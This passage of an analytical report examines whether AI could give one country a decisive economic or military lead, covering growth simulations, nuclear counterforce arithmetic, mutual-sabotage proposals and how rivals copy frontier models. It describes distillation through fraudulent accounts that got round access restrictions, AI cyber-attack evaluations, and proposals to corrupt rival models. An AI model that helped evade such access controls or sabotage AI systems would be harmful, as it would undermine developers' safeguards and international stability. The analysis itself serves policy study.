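| λx | Whether a technology lead fades (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
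| λz | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much experience from deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
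| η | Output of one unit of AI labour relative to a human's (part of Δz) | 1 to 16 |

A λx of −0.14 means that imitation would halve a technology lead in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which the AI research loop sustains itself.

The model behaves differently depending on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly capital adjusts:

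| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts fast** | Case 1: the loop between technology and deployment decides the outcome. | Case 2: it also matters how fast the leader turns income into hardware. |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | Case 3: the test is the same as in Case 1, but the income gap opens more slowly. | Case 4: reinvestment still matters, with a further delay from capital. |

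In Cases 1 and 3, the gaps close after the head start ends if two conditions hold:

*λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ*

The second condition is about whether the leads in technology and deployment fade faster than they reinforce each other. A technology lead increases deployment (ρ), and deployment improves the technology (β). If each lead fades fast enough, both eventually disappear despite this feedback. If not, both grow, even though each would fade without the other.

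Sytsma illustrates this with several invented scenarios. In the "scaling wall", λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The sum of λx and λz is negative, and their product (0.0625) is greater than the product of β and ρ (0.005), so the follower catches up. In the "development flywheel", λx and λz are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The sum is still negative, but the product of λx and λz (0.04) is now less than the product of β and ρ (0.81), so the leader pulls away. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since a technology lead would fade by itself in this scenario.

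Scarce hardware slows the growth of the gap but does not stop it. In Case 2, the gap keeps growing if λx(λh + μ) is less than βμ, and in this scenario the values are 0.02 and 0.09. By these equations, the logarithm of the gap would double about every four and a half years, compared with every year if hardware were plentiful.

### What happened in the simulations

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. For each length, he tried fast and slow capital and drew the uncertain parameters at random from their ranges, with every value equally likely. In the model, the leader has a decisive economic advantage whenever the gaps between the two countries are self-reinforcing. He separately counted the runs in which the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start out equal, the leader's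 income per person has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get there.

| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps grow, income below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
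| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed. In runs where the gap grew but did not reach 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs count as decisive in the model because the gap would keep growing, but few governments would consider a rival with that lead unbeatable.

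The percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Five-eighths of the range for λx is positive, and every positive value makes the gaps grow, so that range alone determines the result of most runs. The other parameters' ranges also favour the leader. When λx and λz are both negative, their product never exceeds 0.108, while βρ averages 0.25.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. In another 80, the leader got there by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in only two through the development flywheel, because deployment usually ran into a chip shortage first. The range for λx implies that technology leads faded on their own in roughly 1,500 of the 4,000 runs. Only about 5% of those produced a 100-fold gap, compared with more than three-quarters of the runs with an intelligence explosion. An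 extreme lead is therefore possible in this model without self-improving AI, but uncommon.

In Sytsma's plain-language summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run with an intelligence explosion took about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap, although some took only three. The median run without one took about 14.5 years.

### What the follower could do about it

In a further set of runs, the follower acted once the leader's income had reached five times its own. Sytsma tried two packages of measures. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for example by cutting supplies. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards and procurement rules. The figures below are the share of runs in which the follower prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years:

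| Cause of the lead | Measure | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Where denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it still delayed it. The medium version delayed the gap by about 5 years if there was no intelligence explosion, but by less than one year if there was one.

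The measures do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are small. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while the model allows values up to 0.5, so the technology lead remains self-reinforcing in most of these runs. A measure that stopped the leader's research would work better, if a follower had one.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this for an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap only about 25% of the time even if it began early enough, but roughly twice as often as when it began at the five-fold mark. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and how strong the denial was made a large difference.

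The experiment does not test American chip controls, which work in the opposite direction, with the leader restricting the follower. It is more relevant to what China might do if it fell far behind, such as withholding critical minerals from American manufacturers.

### Assumptions behind the extreme results

Sytsma based the rate at which deployment leads fade on the spread of smartphones, and the rate at which hardware leads fade on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. But he found no precedent for β and ρ, the parameters that drive the flywheel, and let them range from zero to one.

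The upper limit for λx comes from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. The calculation uses four times, then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology as a whole and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead over the follower, which gives about 0.5. This conversion looks too favorable to the leader. The estimate describes progress that is faster by a fixed amount, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that, the lead grows faster in the model than the estimate implies.

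Holding the parameters fixed also pushes the results towards extremes. In reality, a follower has more to copy as it falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

His most important assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. He accepts that this is unusual in economics, where researchers typically assume that technology makes human work more valuable, but he adopts it because common definitions of AGI imply it. Under this assumption, a shortage of human workers never limits what additional AI labour can produce.

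### Why many economists expect slower growth

Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, make a detailed case for doubt in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, production is a chain of interdependent tasks, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", limit total output. If software made up 2% of an economy and every other task stayed as slow as before, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

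They use the same framework to attribute about half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk at Princeton. They argue that machines have improved much faster than people, so a task starts to improve faster once a machine takes it over. In the March draft, the gap is at least 3 percentage points a year, though they warn that the draft's numbers may change. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), gave at least 5 points for a similar comparison.

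The two models differ in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In RAND's model it is infinite, while Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1 between tasks. If a country went from 9 to 99 units of AI labour per human worker, with each unit as productive as a person, its effective labour would rise tenfold under perfect substitution (infinite σ). If σ between human and AI labour were 0.5, the formula in RAND's appendix would give a rise of only 10%, because human work would be the bottleneck.

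Sytsma concludes in an appendix that a decisive advantage remains possible with imperfect substitution. But the argument there that extra AI labour approaches its full effect as deployment grows holds only when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1. Below 1, the effect shrinks towards zero. Even then, growth need not stay slow, because in Jones and Tonetti's model machines gradually take over more tasks. The dispute is about how soon machines will take over nearly all of them.

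*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not accelerate until automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Similarly, RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) projects that economies in which autonomous agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce will grow at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045 than economies that use AI as a tool, but that partial use of agents will bring much smaller gains.

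The forecasts from Jones and Tonetti's model depend on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. The model's fastest scenario has growth of 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor, a blogger, expects at least 30% by then because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

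These growth rates have very different consequences for Davidson's argument. A bloc 14 years ahead of its rival on the same growth path would be about 1.5 times as large as the rival if both grew at 3% a year, about 5.5 times at 13%, and about 39 times at 30%. At 13%, the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, the rival would have about 15% of the two blocs' combined output. It would have lost severely in standing but would still matter economically.

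Weak links also affect who gets the money. If a few scarce inputs limit everyone's growth, their owners can charge high prices, and a country that leads in AI has to share its gains with the countries that supply its lithography machines, memory or minerals. It could avoid this by learning to make these things itself, and capable AI agents would help. Until then, faster AI progress would let its suppliers charge more.

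Davidson sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily, and Sytsma's model has no armies, alliances or third parties. But a government that expected to fall permanently behind would have strong reasons to use force while it still could, and the years of growth that both describe would give it time to notice.

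## Could AI make one country militarily unbeatable?

A military lead might let a country dominate sooner than an economic one, because a country that could disarm its rivals would not need to outgrow them. The main obstacle is nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They expect that even a large lead in AI will not let one nuclear-armed state dominate another as long as deterrence holds. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength. Yet neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on the matters it cares about most.

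AI could therefore make a country much stronger without making it unbeatable. To be unbeatable, the country would have to either remove its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack (their second-strike capability) or find a form of pressure that nuclear weapons cannot deter. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might create such a form of pressure, but notes that sanctions, cyber operations and propaganda have a poor record of coercing nuclear-armed states.

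### New weapons, drones and intelligence

AI could speed up weapons research in general. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the ability to develop and field new inventions faster than anyone else would matter more than any single invention. To do this, AI agents would have to produce designs that work outside a simulation, and the country would still have to test prototypes, build the weapons in quantity and train crews.

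Mass autonomous weapons need less invention and more manufacturing. AI would have to steer thousands of drones, recognise targets and keep the drones coordinated when the enemy jams their signals. The country would also need factories to build the drones and a way to get short-range ones close to their targets. A country with strong manufacturing could gain more from these weapons than the country with the best AI models. A weaker state can also use surprise, as Ukraine did when it smuggled weapons deep into Russia to attack airfields.

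Intelligence and command require the fewest new machines. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI would have to find the important patterns in time for commanders to respond. Rivals might not notice the improvement, because nothing visible would change. But commanders would still need to trust the results and have forces close enough to act on them.

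Armed forces already use AI for some of these tasks. Israel has used it to suggest targets in Gaza, and Ukraine has used drones that can steer themselves over the last part of a flight if jamming cuts off the pilot. Both cases are weak evidence about whether AI could help a country defeat a major power. Israel was fighting Hamas, which had no air force or nuclear weapons. In the other war, Russia and Ukraine both used drones and adapted to each other's methods.

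### Cyber attack as a sudden decisive weapon

A new weapon could appear suddenly if it consisted only of software. Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as an exceptional ability to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's networks. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, was based on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans in the field. At the rates in the earlier example, about 50,000 chips could run a million agents.

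To win a war this way, the agents would have to find unknown flaws, enter well-defended networks, stay there unnoticed and disable many systems at once. Some of those systems may not be connected to the internet, so somebody would first need physical access to them. The attacker would also need forces ready to exploit the disruption, because an army that loses its communications for a few hours still has its weapons.

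AI models can already find software vulnerabilities. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to take over a rival's missile-warning system outright, but he believes AI could help an attacker confuse the system, slow it down or make its operators doubt it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far AI models can get in attacks on simulated networks. A model that completes such an attack can carry out a long series of steps without help, which is useful to a spy or a criminal. But the result does not show that the model could disable a secret military network whose defenders are watching for it. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker preparing for war could not rehearse against the real network either, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a nuclear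 attack, and that a simulation would only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

### Missiles in silos and on trucks

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy even before the recent advances in AI. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them. But better accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors have made the weapons harder to hide, and cuts after the Cold War have left fewer of them to destroy.

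The change is clearest for missile silos. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an International Security policy brief by Lieber and Press, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

Suppose a rival has 200 silos and each warhead independently has a 90% chance of destroying its target. One warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos intact. Two per silo would leave about two intact, with only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Three per silo would raise that chance to about 82%, but the attacker would need 600 warheads. The attacker would also have to strike before the rival launched. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and many nuclear states plan to fire as soon as their sensors detect an attack. Pimpale thinks submarines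 could cut the warning time by firing missiles on a flatter path, covering 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which are easy to destroy but hard to find. AI could compare images of the trucks with satellite data and shrink the area an attacker would have to search or bombard. Lieber and Press showed how well modern sensors could cover North Korea's roads. But they caution in a footnote against applying the result to countries as large as Russia and China, as Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*.

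A defender with weaker AI can still make the search harder by covering roads with netting, building decoys or driving the trucks faster. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

### The arithmetic of twelve submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to destroy, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has twelve submarines, and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all twelve is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. At 99% per submarine, it rises to about 89%. To be 99% sure of destroying all twelve, the attacker would need about a 99.92% chance of destroying each one.

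In practice the chances would not be independent. The attacker would use the same sensors, software and assumptions against every submarine, so one flaw could affect them all. The defender would also respond:

| Assumption | Chance of destroying all twelve |
|---|---|
| 90% against each, independently | 28% |
| 90%, but the attacker finds either all of them or none | 90% |
| 99% against each, independently | 89% |
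| 99%, but with a 10% chance that the whole method fails | 80% |
| Countermeasures reduce 99% to 95% | 54% |

If the average chance of destroying each submarine stays at 90%, the attacker is more likely to destroy them all when the strikes tend to succeed or fail together. Failure is also worse, because the attacker then faces the entire fleet. If there is a 10% chance that the rival has secretly defeated the whole method of attack, better aim cannot raise the chance of destroying every submarine above 90%. A leader could not measure the risk of such a countermeasure with a trial strike.

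The attacker must also destroy everything else at the same time. If the rival also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each submarine and launcher, the chance of destroying them all would fall to about 32%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a formula for how valuable a successful first strike must be before it is worth attempting:

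*V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π*

Here π is the chance of destroying the whole arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is set to zero, the prize must be worth about two and a half times D to justify a strike with a 28% chance of success, but only about 13% of D when the chance is 89%. The formula treats nuclear war as an ordinary bet, though, and a leader who could not accept losing several cities would demand much better odds.

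The same paper argues that the AGI race lacks this restraint because the loser would have no credible second strike. That conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that the winner would dominate in every domain. A country that lost the race would still have its submarines unless the winner could find and destroy them.

### Whether AI could find the submarines

The ocean is large, and seawater blocks most of the signals that reveal ships and aircraft. Sound travels further, but background noise and underwater conditions distort it, and engineers design submarines to be quiet. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

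AI might help find submarines by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. Pimpale proposes using many radar satellites to look for the wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface. Other satellites could use pulses of light to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would see submarines only temporarily, so an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each one. Current drones have trouble operating on their own, and many have limited endurance.

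Besides developing the software, the attacker would have to launch the satellites, build the drones and place some of its sensors in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam signals, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or keep its real submarines close to home. AI could help the defender too. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that it may improve deception more than detection, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine".

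The historical record partly supports both sides. Lieber and Press report that the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy agrees that the Americans were good at tracking these submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisier then and had to pass through narrow waters, but he says the Americans could never have carried out a fully disarming strike. Ludvik adds that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence, so they could not establish how vulnerable today's submarines are. Winter-Levy also cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

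### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete strike. But if one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads and the defences stopped 99% of them, two would get through. The defences would have to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish real warheads from cheap decoys. AI could help with both, but the country would still have to build the radars and interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

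Pimpale argues that AI will make such systems much cheaper. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A defender that needs a $10 million interceptor to stop each $1 million missile has to outspend the attacker to keep up, but it could spend less than the attacker if each interceptor cost $100,000.

By his own figures, this would be hard to achieve. Cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, and a tenfold reduction would only bring it down to the cost of the missile. Pimpale also examines the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on making and delivering the product. Even if AI eliminated all their other costs, the total would fall only about two- to threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require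 cutting these production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. He expects cheaper components to provide some of that cut, and defence firms may have more paperwork to eliminate. But rivals could also use AI, even if theirs was less capable, and they could find other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo to do this.

An attacker might instead try to prevent the rival from giving the order to retaliate. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI could help an attacker find mobile command posts or break into computer networks. But a country may still be able to retaliate after its communications fail. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions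 in case the government no longer exists. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, could trigger retaliation if it detected signs that the leadership was dead.

### When a partial advantage becomes dangerous

Experts disagree about whether a strike that destroyed 90% of an enemy's arsenal would be useful. Most academics think it would not, because the remaining weapons could still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long aimed to limit that damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could give a country significant leverage even if some of its enemy's weapons would survive a strike, because its threats to escalate would be more believable.

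Lower-yield weapons could also make leaders more willing to attack. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles would produce little fallout, and estimates that a strike could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But that estimate counts only deaths from the first strike, and the attacker would also have to consider retaliation if the strike failed.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. The leading country might then find its rival's weapons before the rival had time to protect them. The danger would be greatest if the gain came from better analysis of existing data, because the rival might see nothing to respond to. New satellites, drones and interceptors would take longer to build and be easier to notice. Even in a fast takeoff, the leading country would have to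 plan an attack it could not test, and then decide to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

Fear of losing a deterrent could cause a war even if no country can carry out a disarming strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nuclear powers would move closer to hair-trigger alert and react to increasingly ambiguous signs of attack. They might also give lower-ranking officers authority to launch. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system because new weapons leave so little time to decide. Their critics regard automation as highly dangerous.

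A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that winning the AGI race would be less attractive than it sounds. The winner would not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survived, and if deterrence did not survive, every country would be in danger while rivals took risks to save their deterrents.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A country that expected to lose its deterrent might act before that happened. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing comparable threats have sometimes started preventive wars. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two technology executives, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to limit this risk. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival's project close to producing a superintelligence that the rival could use to dominate or might fail to control. They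 called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

MAIM's name resembles mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalating series of measures, from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. The arrangement can be stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

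Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states already have the means to disrupt each other's AI projects. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They want governments to agree on warning steps, tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and eventually verify each other's work. They most want to deter fully autonomous AI research, because it could produce a large lead quickly.

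Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers replied that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives in to it loses its programme, just as it would if the sabotage succeeded. For example, a government that expects an 80% chance of successful sabotage would have no programme if it stopped, but a 20% chance of keeping one if it continued.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if the government continued, it would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would convince rivals that it was seeking dominance, which could lead to harsher action. They also say that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, by slowing the race or discouraging the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable answer to RAND, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that sabotage would prevent one country from dominating.

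Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive", and warned that a state might attack too early on the basis of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a race for superintelligence would risk a mistaken attack with or without MAIM. But that danger would remain under MAIM, and a public commitment to sabotage could make it harder for a government to wait for better information.

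AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe a rival's progress reliably. This is a serious weakness, since CSET found that even an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect in advance. David Abecassis, another critic, adds that autonomous research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts give a range of months to years, and that inspections could allow governments to set earlier limits. But rivals would have to agree to inspections while still distrusting each other.

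Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney, another critic, doubt that the United States or China would gain a decisive lead, because their AI systems are probably only months apart. They also argue that a country might not know who had sabotaged its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research could turn a lead of months into a very large one, and that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it.

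Nuclear weapons also limit sabotage. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power, so a threat to do so is hard to believe unless the attacker thinks its survival is at stake. A cyberattack carries less risk of war, but the developer may be able to repair the damage and start again. A country that is behind but could copy the leader's models within months would have much less reason to try either.

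## How quickly can rivals copy frontier AI?

The best Chinese models match what American ones could do roughly four to eight months earlier, depending on who measures the gap and how. Chinese developers do original research, but imitation also helps them stay this close. Davidson found imitation the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. How much a follower gains depends on whether it copies an idea, some of a model's abilities or the complete model.

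### What a follower can copy

Rivals can learn methods from published research. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper. The leaders can learn from their followers' papers too. Published research has become less useful to followers because the leading American companies now keep most details of their best models secret.

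Knowing that a method works can help rivals reproduce it, even if the details are secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several other laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release. Such followers know that success is possible, but they still have to find the method. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the cost of experimenting.

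When a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone with suitable chips can run it or train it further, though they do not get the data or experience that went into it. At present, open-weight releases mostly spread Chinese technology to other countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably attract the best people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

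Theft could give a rival the most. A spy who copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) would get all of the model's capabilities, even if the developer had never released it. Stolen code or research notes would also help a rival build later models, if it had the staff and chips to use them. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. If security at most AI laboratories is as poor as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, a determined state could probably steal much more.

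### Distillation and the dispute over it

Rivals can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation. They send the model many questions and tasks, then train their own model on the answers.

The method works much better for some abilities than for others. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models from the Qwen series, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Epoch AI compares their scores on competition mathematics (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA):

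| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, middle | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but less than half of its score in science. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs for a broad range of abilities several times over, but probably not tenfold. The follower also needs chips to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

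In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions to collect model outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate technique in general, and laboratories routinely use it on their own models. It objected to the false accounts and the breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

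These exchanges could have been very useful. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. But only Anthropic can see the account records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

The US government joined the dispute in July, within a week of Moonshot releasing its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot did not immediately respond in public, and that the Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before and credited the country's own research and investment. According to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*,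 several researchers complained that the claim lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The dates also cast some doubt on the accusation. Fable came out in June and Kimi K3 on 16 July. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* cites a pseudonymous commentator who claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. Fable therefore seems unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities. But Moonshot could have used Fable in the last weeks of training, and the dates do not weaken Anthropic's earlier complaint, which concerned older Claude models.

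If Chinese developers do rely heavily on distillation, how far they lag depends partly on how willing American companies are to sell access to their models. A company could slow them by keeping its best model for itself or for selected customers, but it would lose revenue from wider sales.

### Measuring the gap

Three organisations regularly measure AI models' capabilities. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks open models separately on its *Open-weight models* page. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in a May 2026 report and a newer Z.ai model in *Assessment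 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Comparison | Period or model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, overall | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
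| Chinese and American models, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

To compare the two countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and finds the last date when the best American score was no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

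Epoch AI uses a more generous test for open models. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is clearly better. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results, and the open model has to come out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, Epoch AI finds that the average lag rises from four months to six.

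The measured lag also depends on the date from which one counts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The lag is eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, but five if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which took the American frontier past Kimi's level. CAISI and AISI mostly give the age of the model that the follower matches, which tends to produce a longer lag than Epoch AI's method.

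AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills narrowed. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

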